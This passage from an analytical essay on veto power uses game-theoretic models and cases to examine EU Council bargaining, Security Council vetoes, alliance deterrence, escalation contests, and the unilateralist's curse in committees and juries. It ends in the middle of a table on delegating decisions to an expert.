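Suppose town A wants a deeper harbour channel, which is worth 30 to A, but B would lose 10 in fishing. Town B wants a coastal road, which is worth 30 to B, but A would lose 10. Each town would block the other's project if it came up alone. If the council takes them together, each town gains 20, so neither objects and both projects pass. B's vote for the channel would seem to go against its own interest if considered without the road.

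König and Junge tested whether such trades could explain the Council's record by combining proposals at random, up to ten at a time, from the same policy field or the same period. They worked out which governments would prefer each bundle to the status quo. Support rose quickly once a bundle held a few proposals. It did not rise this way when the preferences were random, so the effect depends on what the governments actually wanted. Both kinds of deal are practical in the Council because ambassadors handle disputes from many fields at once, while ministers settle the rest within their own field.

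The trades work partly because the Commission is careful about what it proposes. In cases where König and Junge knew a government's position, the government wanted more European integration than the status quo 64 per cent of the time and less only 8 per cent. A government that disliked one proposal usually had others it wanted passed.

Other scholars attribute this restraint to a norm of consensus. König and Junge find it odd that governments supposedly bound by such a norm keep trying to change the voting rules. Their objection is fair but not decisive, since a government may follow a norm and still want protection in case it breaks down. They acknowledge that their own evidence shows only that profitable trades were available, and that nobody observed the trades themselves. In justice and home affairs, where their method predicted the least consensus, no government voted no, although they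 had data on only two proposals.

### Blocking one thing to get another

Linking issues helps governments agree, but it can also give one of them a reason to veto a proposal it doesn't oppose, since the veto might win concessions on another issue. Van Elteren and Kleshnina's model leaves out these concessions. In the model, a member never blocks a proposal it doesn't oppose, because it would always lose by doing so.

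EU sanctions need the consent of every member government, and from June 2025 Slovakia held up the eighteenth package of sanctions against Russia before dropping its veto. It did not oppose the sanctions themselves, according to Energy Connects' *Slovakia Lifts Block on Russia Sanctions, Accepts EU Guarantees* (2025). It objected to a separate plan to end imports of Russian gas, which Slovakia buys under a contract that runs to 2034. That plan did not need unanimity, as IntelliNews' *EU approve eighteenth sanctions package after Slovakia drops veto* explains, so Slovakia could not veto it and blocked the sanctions instead.

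Slovakia blocked the package six times. In July its prime minister, Robert Fico, accepted written guarantees from the Commission about the gas plan and let the sanctions pass, saying that further blocking "would now endanger our interests". The Warsaw research centre OSW (2025) noted that the details of the deal remained secret and that Slovakia was threatening to block later packages too. Whatever the guarantees were worth, the gas plan went ahead, so the veto won Slovakia some compensation but did not change the policy.

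Hungary tried something similar on a larger scale in 2026. In late January a Russian strike on a pumping station in Ukraine stopped Russian oil flowing through the Druzhba pipeline to Hungary and Slovakia. On 20 February Hungary announced that it would block a €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine, which the EU had given preliminary approval in December, until the oil flowed again (Kyiv Independent, *Hungary blocks EU's 90 billion euro loan to Ukraine*, 2026). Two days later, it extended the block to the twentieth sanctions package.

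The dispute ended on 22 April, when the oil started moving again and EU ambassadors approved both the loan and the sanctions, according to OSW's *Oil for a loan* (2026). The timing strongly suggests a bargain, though Ukraine might have reopened the pipeline around then anyway. Hungary had leverage because Ukraine badly needed the loan and had much less to lose by letting the oil through than by going without the money.

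Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, has since left office. Jozwiak reports in *EU's 'Swiss Cheese' Russian Sanctions Package Exposes Persistent Divisions* that diplomats had expected his departure to make sanctions easier to agree. Instead, governments clashed over Russian fish, travel visas and an oil price cap, and cut back the next package in July 2026. This would fit the idea that the least willing member sets the limit, because once that member stops objecting, the next least willing sets it instead. Some of these governments may also have had objections earlier but let Hungary do the vetoing, although one package isn't enough to establish that.

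On 1 September 2026, 11 governments, including those of France, Germany and Spain, were pressing the EU to explore replacing unanimity with qualified majority voting in foreign policy, according to Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026).

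## When the others can retaliate or go around a veto

The 11 governments asking the EU to explore majority voting want a way to act when one member refuses. In most of the models so far, a veto ends the matter, and the refuser risks nothing worse than less cooperation later. In practice, the others can often override a refusal, shut the refuser out, punish it or go ahead without it. In December 2011 the United Kingdom blocked a change to the EU's treaties, and less than three months later 25 other members signed a separate treaty on budget discipline.

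### A veto game with a third move

Suppose three towns want the barrier and need the consent of a fourth, which owns the land at the river mouth. The barrier is worth only 10 to the river-mouth town and its share of the cost is 20, so it would rather refuse. If it refuses, the other three can accept the decision and lose the 30 that the barrier would have brought each of them, or 90 in all. Or they can escalate, for instance by going to court to force the barrier through, and get the barrier but lose a further K in legal fees, delay and bad feeling.

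The three towns escalate only if the refusal costs them more than K. If K is 60, going to court leaves them 30 better off than accepting the refusal. If K is 120, it leaves them 30 worse off, so they accept. K is therefore their escalation threshold, the loss above which they stop tolerating a veto. The threshold is higher when the outcome in court is uncertain. With an even chance of winning, it is 2K.

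The river-mouth town has to guess what they will do. Compared with consenting, it gains g if its refusal stands and loses h if the others override it. If the chance of escalation is q, refusing is worth (1 − q)g − qh on average, which is positive only when

q < g/(g + h)

The town saves 10 by staying out of a barrier it doesn't want, so g is 10. If losing in court would cost it a further 30, it should refuse only if the chance of escalation is below 10/40, or 25 per cent. If losing would cost it 90, the limit falls to 10 per cent.

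When everyone knows both K and what the refusal costs, the chance of escalation after a refusal is either 0 or 1. The river-mouth town refuses when the others would not go to court and consents when they would, so nobody ever goes to court. The power to override the veto then settles every large dispute, but a historian could not detect this by counting court cases.

Punishment is harder to threaten convincingly than going to court. If the three towns respond to a refusal by closing their roads to the river-mouth town's lorries, they harm themselves too and still have no barrier. Once the town has refused, they would do better to let it go. Punishing makes sense only if it discourages later refusals, which requires the same kind of repeated dealings that restrain vetoes in consensus bodies.

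### Just below the threshold

In this game, vetoes should cluster on matters where a veto would cause the others a loss slightly below K. If the loss would exceed K, the holder doesn't dare use the veto. If it would be far below K, the holder often has too little to gain to make a fight worthwhile. This prediction assumes that the holder's gain grows with the others' loss. It is hard to test because outsiders can't observe K, and if they infer it from the vetoes that the others tolerated, no result could contradict the prediction.

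A veto holder who can choose how much to obstruct has an even clearer reason to stop just short of the point where the others would respond. Suppose the river-mouth town can attach conditions to its consent that transfer money to it from the other towns, and everyone knows that the others will go to court over a loss of 40. The town asks for 39. If the others judge each demand separately, it can ask for 39 again next year.

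The economist Thomas Schelling described this tactic in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with the example of a child who, told not to go in the water, sits on the bank with his feet in it. He then stands up, then begins to wade, and no single action goes far enough beyond the last to justify a quarrel.

The others can respond by keeping their threshold vague. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 60, and the river-mouth town loses 10 if it provokes a court case. A demand of x in that range then leads to court with probability (x − 20)/40. The town's average gain is x(60 − x)/40 − 10(x − 20)/40, which is largest at x = 25.

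| The others' threshold | Best demand | Chance of escalation | River-mouth town's average gain | Others' average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 40 | Just under 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Anywhere from 20 to 60 | 25 | 12.5% | 20.6 | 24.7 |

Vagueness cuts the demand by more than a third, although the average threshold is still 40. But the dispute ends in court one time in eight, which leaves both sides worse off than a demand of 20 would have.

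The refuser can also misjudge the range. If the river-mouth town wrongly believed that the threshold lay between 40 and 80, it would ask for 40 and think it was safe, but the real chance of a court case would be one half.

### Acting without the Security Council

In *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, Voeten (2001) added the power to act alone to a model of the UN Security Council. He asked how a superpower gets what it wants from the Council when its rivals hold vetoes.

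Policy towards a troublesome government can be placed on a line from 0 (full-scale intervention) to 1 (leaving it alone). A superpower wants 0, a challenger with a veto wants 1, and the status quo is 0.8. Each country prefers policies closer to its own ideal.

If the Council is the only route, the winset is empty and nothing passes, because the two want to move in opposite directions from 0.8.

If the superpower can act alone, it can get a policy of 0 at a cost of 0.5. That is as good for it as a policy of 0.5 without the cost, and better than the status quo, so its threat to act is believable. The challenger now compares a draft resolution with 0, its worst outcome, rather than with 0.8, so it prefers any compromise above 0. The superpower accepts any compromise up to 0.5. Resolutions between 0 and 0.5 can therefore pass, and the result depends on who has the better bargaining position.

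This is the override game again, with a loss from refusal of 0.8 and a K of 0.5. If K, the penalty for acting alone, were 0.9, the superpower would prefer the status quo, and the challenger could veto safely.

Voeten found that the agreements the outside option makes possible are usually not at the superpower's ideal point. The challenger still gets some concession, because its consent spares the superpower the burden of acting alone.

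The challenger may also consent because a resolution limits the scope of an intervention, as Game Theory 101's *Insincere Voting on the Security Council* points out. A state that expects the intervention to happen anyway may prefer one that the Council has constrained.

### When the challenger doubts the threat

The challenger may not know what acting alone would cost the superpower. Suppose it thinks the cost is either 0.5, in which case the superpower will act, or 0.9, in which case the superpower is bluffing. The superpower insists on a resolution at 0.5.

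If the challenger lets the resolution through, it ends up 0.5 from its ideal. If it vetoes, it ends up 0.2 away if the superpower was bluffing, because the status quo survives, and 1 away if the threat was real. The veto therefore gains it g = 0.3 against a bluff and loses it h = 0.5 against a real threat, so the challenger vetoes when it puts the chance of real action below 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 per cent.

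The challenger can misjudge the superpower's cost of acting alone in two ways. If the challenger vetoes and the cost is really 0.5, the superpower acts alone. This leaves the superpower with the equivalent of 0.5 and the challenger with 0, although both would have preferred a resolution at 0.4. If the challenger gives way and the cost is really 0.9, the Council approves an intervention that the superpower would never have started by itself. Voeten derives both results in a fuller model that also lets the superpower act with an ally.

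The superpower can't remove the doubt by announcing that its costs are low, since a bluffing superpower would announce the same thing.

Voeten uses the model to help explain Kosovo. In 1998 and early 1999 the United States and its allies wanted the Council's backing for force against Yugoslavia, but Russia was opposed. NATO began bombing without authorisation on 24 March 1999. Russia had some reason to think NATO wouldn't do this. Voeten's bibliography lists Russian newspaper articles headlined "Russia's Victory in Kosovo", from October 1998, and "Yugoslavia Will Not Be Bombarded for the Time-Being", from a month before the bombing.

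The explanation is plausible, but the same events would also fit if Russia expected the bombing and refused anyway. Suppose a government gains an amount a at home by taking a stand, whatever happens next. It should then refuse whenever q is below (g + a)/(g + h). If a is as large as h, it refuses even when certain that the others will go ahead. Newspaper headlines can show that Russians doubted NATO's resolve, but not that Moscow would have compromised without that doubt.

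The official veto list in the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* records has no entry on Kosovo for 1998 or 1999. The allies never put a resolution authorising force to a vote, because they expected to lose it. Veto counts leave out drafts that sponsors drop for this reason.

### How often the permanent members veto

Voeten was explaining the Council of the 1990s, when vetoes were rare. Permanent members blocked only ten drafts in that decade, the fewest in the UN's history, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026). Sievers and Daws's running tally, *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), gives these figures up to 7 April 2026.

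| Permanent member | All vetoes | Vetoes since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 320 | 88 |

The total of 320 leaves out two vetoes on the choice of a Secretary-General, because Council members cast them in private and no official record names the members responsible. Sixty of the 320 blocked new UN members, and the Soviet Union cast 51 of those. Russia and China's vetoes on Iran sanctions in September 2026 and another Russian veto in October bring the total to at least 323.

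Vetoes have become more common since the period Voeten studied. Security Council Report counts 30 vetoed drafts in the 25 years from 1990 to 2014 and 37 in the ten years from 2015 to 2024, so the yearly rate roughly tripled. China cast 15 vetoes from 2007 to the end of 2025, all alongside Russia.

In Voeten's terms, a state loses little by vetoing when it doesn't expect the others to act without the Council. Syria fits this reasonably well. Fourteen of the 37 drafts were about Syria, and Russia vetoed all 14. From September 2015 Russia had forces there, which made it far more dangerous for anyone else to intervene against the Syrian government. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites four days after a Russian veto, but they kept the attack small and didn't try to change the course of the war.

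But the count may also be rising because permanent members disagree more than they did in the 1990s, or because governments sometimes force a vote on a hopeless draft to make a rival veto it in public. Since 2022 the General Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, has had a standing mandate to hold a debate after each veto. On 1 October 2026, for example, it debated the Iran veto cast two weeks earlier. The Uniting for Peace procedure also lets the Assembly take up matters on which the Council is deadlocked. The Assembly can recommend action but can't order sanctions or the use of force, so these procedures embarrass the vetoing member more than they override its veto.

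A veto doesn't always keep things as they were. On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco annexed in 1975. The draft backed Moroccan sovereignty and would have closed the UN's 35-year-old peacekeeping mission at the end of April 2027. Russia then proposed extending the mission for a year. Lederer (2026) reports in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that this second draft failed, with three votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions, and that the mission's mandate expired the next day.

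Russia's veto stopped the Council from endorsing Morocco's plan, but the mission ended six months sooner than it would have under the American draft. Without an agreement, the existing deadline remained in force, and the United States could let it pass without using its own veto. *Beyond the Veto* (Gaston 2026) draws on earlier cases to describe three ways the General Assembly could respond.

### When a group must agree before it retaliates

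So far the others have acted as a single player. Often they are a group with its own voting rule, so the credibility of a threat to retaliate depends on how likely the group is to vote to carry it out.

*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models an alliance that owns its weapons jointly and votes on whether to use them. No such alliance exists. NATO comes closest, but American nuclear weapons in Europe remain under American control.

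In the model, an attacker gains B if the alliance doesn't retaliate and loses C if it does. If R is the chance of retaliation, the attacker's expected gain is (1 − R)B − RC, so it attacks when R is below B/(B + C). The veto holder's condition has the same form. If B and C are equal, the attacker attacks when the chance of retaliation is below one half.

Suppose the alliance has four members, each of which votes to retaliate after a real attack with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Each also has a 0.1 chance of voting to retaliate when there was no attack, perhaps because it blames the wrong country for an accident. The last column shows how large the attacker's gain must be, as a multiple of its possible loss, for an attack to be worthwhile.

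| Votes needed | Retaliation after a real attack | Retaliation after a false alarm | Attack pays if B exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 34.4% | 624 × C |
| 2 | 97.3% | 5.2% | 36 × C |
| 3 | 81.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 × C |
| 4 | 41.0% | 0.01% | 0.7 × C |

Requiring unanimity almost rules out a mistaken strike by the alliance, but it also gives an attacker a better than even chance of avoiding retaliation. If the attacker gains 100 when the alliance does not retaliate and loses 100 when it does, attacking is worth 18 on average against an alliance that needs all four votes and −64 against one that needs three. The unanimity rule makes the alliance's threat weak even though each of the four members is quite determined.

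Aambø tested seven ways of weighting four members' votes against 14 combinations of determination and accuracy. Equal votes did best on average at telling real attacks from false alarms. Giving one member a veto at most thresholds did slightly worse, and giving one member the whole decision did much worse, because the other members can't correct that member's mistakes. Unequal weights beat equal ones only in some cases where the members with more votes also had better judgement.

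In Aambø's tests, the alliance did best with a threshold of two votes out of four. Aambø calls this majority rule, but under the paper's definition a majority is more than half, which would be three votes. In the table above, moving from three votes to two raises the chance of a justified response by 15 percentage points and the chance of a mistaken one by 5 points.

Aambø's measure subtracts one chance from the other, so it treats a missed response and a mistaken strike as equally bad. If real attacks and false alarms were equally common, an alliance that thought a mistaken strike more than about three times as bad as a missed response, as seems likely with nuclear weapons, should insist on three votes.

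Much also depends on members voting independently, which Aambø acknowledges is highly unlikely in a real alliance. Allies share intelligence and talk to one another. If their votes always matched, the alliance would retaliate after 80 per cent of real attacks and 10 per cent of false alarms, whatever the threshold. Sharing intelligence would make unanimity a much more credible deterrent, but it would remove the protection against false alarms, which is the main reason for requiring unanimity.

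An attacker can also reduce the members' willingness to retaliate. A limited or ambiguous attack might lower each member's chance of voting to retaliate from 0.8 to 0.6. Under the three-vote rule, retaliation would then happen only 48 per cent of the time. If the attacker's gain and punishment shrank in proportion, attacking would now be worthwhile, just as the river-mouth town does better by asking for 39 instead of 41.

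The alliance members could avoid the problem by keeping the right to respond individually. Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty obliges each member to take "such action as it deems necessary", individually and together with the others. One ally's refusal may prevent a joint decision, but it doesn't stop the others from fighting.

### Contests of nerve

In all these cases, one side refuses or attacks and the other responds once. Other standoffs escalate step by step. Either side can back down at any point, but neither fully controls the danger. Schelling called the tactic used in these standoffs a "threat that leaves something to chance".

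*Impartial Combinatorial Games and the Nuclear Escalation Ladder* (Garg, 2026) models such standoffs as a ladder with a disaster at the top. Two sides take turns climbing one or two rungs, and the side that reaches the top loses. If the ladder has ten rungs, the side that moves first loses, because its opponent can always bring each pair of turns to three rungs, which leaves the first side one rung from the top after three rounds. With 11 rungs, the first side can climb one and leave its opponent with ten. Adding a rung can therefore make starting a crisis either safer or more dangerous. But the result depends on neither side being able to stay where it is, which most governments in a crisis would like to do.

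Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, model a conflict in which either side can back down. Each side secretly decides how far to go before conceding. Disaster strikes at a random point that neither side knows, and if nobody has conceded by then, both get 0. Otherwise the side that concedes first gets 1, and the other gets 1 plus v, the value it puts on winning. Each side has an estimate of its own v but knows only the range of possible values for its opponent's.

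Holding on a little longer gives a side some chance that its opponent will concede, which is worth v, and some extra chance of disaster, which would lose it the payoff of 1 it could have had by conceding. A side holds on as long as the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. If v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a side with v = 0.2 concedes once the accumulated chance of disaster reaches about 2 per cent. At v = 0.5 it waits until 18 per cent, and at 0.8 until 55 per cent. A side with v = 0.8 rarely faces the full risk, because its opponent usually concedes first.

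Averaged over all values, the standoff ends peacefully 87 per cent of the time. If each side knew only that its own v averages 0.5, the figure would be 80 per cent.

Sorokin and Winter prove that this holds generally when the two sides start out alike and their values are independent. Better knowledge of one's own stakes, for both sides at once, makes peace more likely and leaves each side better off on average. A side that learns it has little at stake gives up sooner, and one concession is enough to end the standoff. A side that learns it has a lot at stake holds out longer, but the extra danger arises only when its opponent holds out too. The effect grows with the stakes:

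| Range of possible values | Chance of peace if neither side knows its own value | Chance of peace if each side knows its own value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 80% | 87% |
| 0 to 2 | 67% | 79% |
| 0 to 10 | 29% | 53% |

Higher stakes reduce the chance of peace, and can leave both sides worse off even though winning is worth more. In one of Sorokin and Winter's examples, high values become more likely, which raises the average value from a half to two-thirds. The chance of peace falls from 87 to 81 per cent, and each side's average payoff falls from 1.15 to 1.12.

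More surprisingly, they also found that the chance of disaster doesn't depend on how dangerous each step is. If every step becomes riskier, both sides concede just enough earlier to keep the total risk the same. The economist Barry Nalebuff proved a similar result in 1986. The result requires both sides to know how dangerous the steps are. If they underestimate the danger, they hold on too long, as the river-mouth town asks for too much when it misjudges the others' threshold.

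The effect is less clear when only one side learns more about its own stakes. If the two sides start out alike, a small improvement in one side's information raises the chance of peace by half as much as the same improvement for both. If they start out different, even a small improvement for one can make disaster more likely. Sorokin and Winter searched numerically for a case in which a large one-sided improvement, starting from equality, did more harm than good. They found none, but they have not proved that none exists.

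At every step of their game, a side can only concede or continue, so neither can offer a compromise. In Voeten's model, the superpower and the challenger could.

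## Vetoes in organisations and mistaken refusals

A reviewer who turns down a sound project may want what the rest of the organisation wants but be wrong about the project, whereas a player in a contest of nerve holds out in the hope of gaining by it. Payments and threats don't help with a mistaken refusal. How much harm the refusal does depends on how the organisation combines its reviewers' judgements.

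### Two reviewers, then five

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of combining judgements. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, so each reviewer has a veto. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. Reviewers in both make errors of omission (rejecting good projects) and errors of commission (accepting bad ones).

Suppose each reviewer passes 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones, and reviewers make mistakes independently.

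| Arrangement | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Hierarchy of two (both must approve) | 64% | 9% |
| Polyarchy of two (one approval is enough) | 96% | 51% |

Out of 100 good and 100 bad projects, an organisation rejects 16 more good ones and 21 more bad ones if it adds a second reviewer with a veto (a hierarchy). It approves 16 more good ones and 21 more bad ones if the second reviewer can approve projects alone (a polyarchy). When good and bad projects are equally common, the hierarchy is better if a bad project loses more than 76 per cent of what a good one earns, because 21 bad projects then lose more than 16 good ones earn. If a bad project loses less than that, the polyarchy is better.

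Neither arrangement requires both reviewers to assess every project. If there are equal numbers of good and bad projects, the second reviewer in the hierarchy sees only the 55 per cent that the first passed, and the second reviewer in the polyarchy sees only the 45 per cent that the first rejected.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the comparison to committees that need k approvals from n members. The best k depends on the loss ratio, which is what the organisation would lose by accepting every bad project divided by what it would gain by accepting every good one. The table applies this model to five of the same reviewers.

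| Approvals needed, of 5 | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass | Loss ratios at which this rule is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | 83% | 0.002 to 0.02 |
| 2 | 99% | 47% | 0.02 to 0.17 |
| 3 | 94% | 16% | 0.17 to 1.5 |
| 4 | 74% | 3% | 1.5 to 14 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.2% | 14 to 135 |

With two reviewers, giving each a veto is the better choice whenever the bad projects would lose more than 0.76 times what the good ones would earn. With five, it is best only when the bad projects would lose at least 14 times what the good ones would earn. Sah and Stiglitz find that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the requirement should rise by less than the number of members added. An organisation that adds reviewers and gives each new one a veto therefore becomes too strict, even if its first two vetoes made sense. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*,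 a later note on the same models, concludes that using a pure hierarchy or a pure polyarchy usually involves some inefficiency.

### Stock pickers

Researchers seldom have records of projects an organisation turned down, which makes omissions hard to count. Mutual funds are an exception because they regularly disclose their holdings, and anyone can look up how the shares they didn't buy performed.

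Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, studied more than 150,000 purchases by 609 funds between late 2004 and early 2007. He used analysts' descriptions to sort the funds into 324 with a single manager, 233 whose managers had to agree on each purchase, and 52 whose managers could each buy alone. He counted an error of commission when a fund bought a share that then did worse than the average of those it might have bought, and an error of omission when it failed to buy one that did better. He then compared each fund's errors with those of 100,000 randomly chosen portfolios of the same size.

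Funds with several managers who could each buy alone bought an average of 26.1 stocks a quarter, against 15.9 for funds whose managers had to agree. The first group also missed fewer good stocks and bought more bad ones, as Sah and Stiglitz predicted. Funds with one manager fell in between, but Csaszar couldn't distinguish them statistically from the funds that required agreement.

The two kinds of error added up to about the same total in all three groups, and that total was no better than chance. A fund's structure changed which mistakes it made but did not make it better at choosing, because share prices are so hard to predict.

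The study has weaknesses. Csaszar assumed that managers decided together whenever a description didn't explain how they worked. He also observed each fund's structure only once, after the purchases, although he estimates that fewer than 1 per cent of funds change structure in a year. The funds chose their own structures, so some other difference between them may explain the result. For example, a fund that prefers volatile shares would buy more of the big losers and miss fewer of the big winners, and his controls for risk may not fully capture this preference.

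### The unilateralist's curse and its mirror

The larger a polyarchy is, the more likely it is to launch a bad project. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes groups in which any one member can launch a project that affects everybody. All the members want what is best for everyone, and each acts on their own estimate of the project's value. The most optimistic member therefore decides whether the project goes ahead, and the most optimistic of many estimates is usually too high.

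Suppose a harmful project has a value of −1, and members' estimates of that value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. A single member mistakes the project for a good one 16 per cent of the time, but at least one of five members does so 58 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought rabbits to Australia for sport in 1859, when many other people could have done so and hadn't.

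When any one member can block a project, the most pessimistic estimate of its value determines the outcome, and that estimate is usually too low. If five reviewers each independently have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a good project, the chance that at least one refuses it is 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). With ten reviewers, it is 65 per cent.

According to Csaszar, IBM once let any department veto a project begun anywhere in the firm, and new product proposals at Procter & Gamble often went through more than 40 reviews before reaching the chief executive. If 40 independent reviewers each passed a good proposal 98 per cent of the time, only 45 per cent of good proposals would survive.

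Bostrom and colleagues treat one person mistakenly blocking a group's action as the same kind of problem as one person mistakenly taking action alone. Their example of blocking comes from Norse myth, in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so Baldr stays in the underworld.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests that members who can act alone should first share what they know. If they still disagree, they can take a majority vote or leave the decision to one person. Even letting the tallest member decide would work fairly well, because that person's estimate is no more likely to be too high than too low.

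Members who can't communicate can still correct for the curse by considering what it would imply about the project if their own decision settled the outcome. Suppose the true values of projects and the errors in members' estimates both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that four members who can each launch a project should do so only if their own estimate is above 1, rather than above zero. By the same reasoning, four members who can each block a project should refuse only if their estimate is below −1, rather than below zero. This cuts the chance of mistakenly refusing a project worth 1 from 50 to 9 per cent, but raises the chance that all four let through a project worth −1 from almost nothing to 6 per cent.

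### When a vote matters

When a decision requires a unanimous vote, each voter has the same reason to discount its own evidence. Suppose three towns will build the barrier only if all of them agree. The ground is equally likely to be firm or sandy, and building on sand would be as bad as failing to build on firm ground. Each town has run its own test of the ground and can't show the others the result. Each test is right two-thirds of the time.

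Town A's test indicates sand. If B or C refuses, A's vote changes nothing, so A should consider the case where both agree. In that case, if B and C vote according to their tests, two tests indicate firm ground and only A's indicates sand. The ground is then firm with probability two-thirds, so A should agree despite its own test.

If every town agreed regardless of its test result, their agreement would carry no information. In equilibrium, a town whose test points to sand agrees 32 per cent of the time.

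Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied this reasoning to juries. They show that when jurors vote strategically, a unanimity rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that a larger jury may convict the innocent more often. This challenges the common defence of unanimous verdicts, that they protect the innocent even if more guilty defendants go free. Similarly, in the towns' game, three towns build on sand 16 per cent of the time and twelve would do so 23 per cent of the time, because each town is more willing to ignore its own test when there are more of them. Even so, the twelve would leave firm ground unused about half the time.

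### Voting no without blocking

Under unanimity, a town with a doubtful test must either agree or stop the barrier. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) proposes a third choice, which is to dissent without vetoing. A project passes if a majority consents and nobody vetoes it.

A town whose test points to sand can now dissent. The barrier goes up if at least two tests point to firm ground, which is the best use of the towns' three tests.

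| Rule and behaviour | Barrier built if ground is firm | Barrier built if ground is sandy | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, each town follows its own test | 30% | 4% | 63% |
| Unanimity, towns vote strategically | 46% | 16% | 65% |
| Majority with a veto | 74% | 26% | 74% |

A town that would lose from the barrier even on firm ground can still protect itself by vetoing under either rule, so the other towns' votes matter only when nobody has such a reason to refuse. Bouton and colleagues prove that members who share the same aim, and those who always oppose the project, do at least as well under majority rule with a veto as under unanimity, whatever their own tests have shown. If a single bad test is reliable enough to outweigh any number of good ones, members with bad tests veto, and the two rules give the same result.

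In some cases, however, the new rule also has a second equilibrium that reproduces unanimity, in which members with bad tests choose between consenting and vetoing and never merely dissent. Bouton and colleagues consider it the less likely of the two. In a laboratory test, *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) found that majority rule with a veto did better than unanimity, as they had argued, and that the strategic model predicted behaviour fairly well.

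A permanent member of the UN Security Council can abstain instead of vetoing a resolution, but the resolution still needs nine yes votes to pass. In a body that decides by consensus, members can stand aside, but nobody counts how many do, so a proposal that most of them doubt passes as easily as one they all like.

### How far to trust these models

Voters in these models can't talk to one another, but jurors and committee members usually can. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) gives conditions under which jurors who can communicate, or whose disagreement leads to a mistrial, have no reason to vote against their own evidence. Unanimity then outperforms every other rule. Bouton and colleagues point out, however, that the result for communication requires jurors to have very similar preferences, and the result for mistrials may require juries to vote repeatedly on the same case.

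It is less certain whether unanimity encourages honest discussion. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), Feddersen said that unanimity didn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. In one laboratory experiment, however, members of groups that needed unanimity told one another the truth more often and made the best decision more often than members of groups that used majority rule, who could more easily leave the responsibility to others.

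People seem to vote strategically. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, with groups of three and six, a large share of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction under unanimity even when their own evidence pointed to innocence. Yet groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. A few people who vote according to their own evidence are enough to cause this, because any one of them can block a conviction that all the strategic voters support.

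The calculations also assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, which is no more likely among colleagues than among allies who share intelligence. If all five reviewers make the same mistakes because they rely on the same faulty reports, they stop 10 per cent of good projects instead of 41 per cent.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. Mistaken early vetoes are harder to correct, since later reviewers can stop a bad drug but never see a good one that an early reviewer rejected. Armstrong would take most care with untested technologies and with small risks of disaster, such as research that makes flu viruses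 more dangerous. These are the cases with very high loss ratios in the table for five reviewers, where giving everyone a veto can be the best rule.

Correcting for the curse could also silence people who are right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that conformity and punishment already discourage people from acting alone, and that those who did so have often done good. One of its examples, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, did good by holding back in 1983, when he correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that lone dissenters have often brought progress, and that society may be better off when some groups find cooperation difficult, such as a criminal cartel that any one boss can wreck by pulling out.

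A further limit is that members must want the same thing. Learning that A's and C's tests point to firm ground should change town B's mind if it refused because its own test pointed to sand, but not if it refused because the barrier would ruin its harbour. In the second case, being the only town to refuse is not a sign of error. The others may not be able to tell these refusals apart, since a town that objects to its share of the cost can also say it is refusing because of the ground.

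### A superior's veto over an expert

In many organisations, the person with the veto knows less than the person making the proposal. A manager who wants to use a subordinate's knowledge but doubts the subordinate's aims may keep a veto as a safeguard. The economist Wouter Dessein found in 2002 that this usually leaves the manager worse off than delegating the decision completely, unless their aims are very far apart.

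Suppose a town council relies on an engineer who knows how high a barrier must be. The right height is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres. The council wants that height, and the engineer wants 1 metre more. If the council leaves the decision to her, the barrier will be 1 metre too high.

Now suppose the council keeps a veto, and no barrier is built if it uses it. If the engineer asks for 1.5 metres, she reveals that only 0.5 metres is needed, and the council would rather have no barrier than one that is 1 metre too high. Because the council would veto some proposals that reveal the true need, she has a reason to hide it. In one equilibrium, there is no barrier when less than 1 metre is needed. When the need is between 1 and 3 metres, the engineer asks for 4, and the council can't tell which height in that range is right. Above 3 metres, she asks for 1 metre more than is needed,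 and the council agrees.

The last column of the table measures the harm by the square of the error in metres, so that large errors count for more.

| Arrangement | What gets built | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Council decides without the engineer | Always 5 metres | 8.3 |
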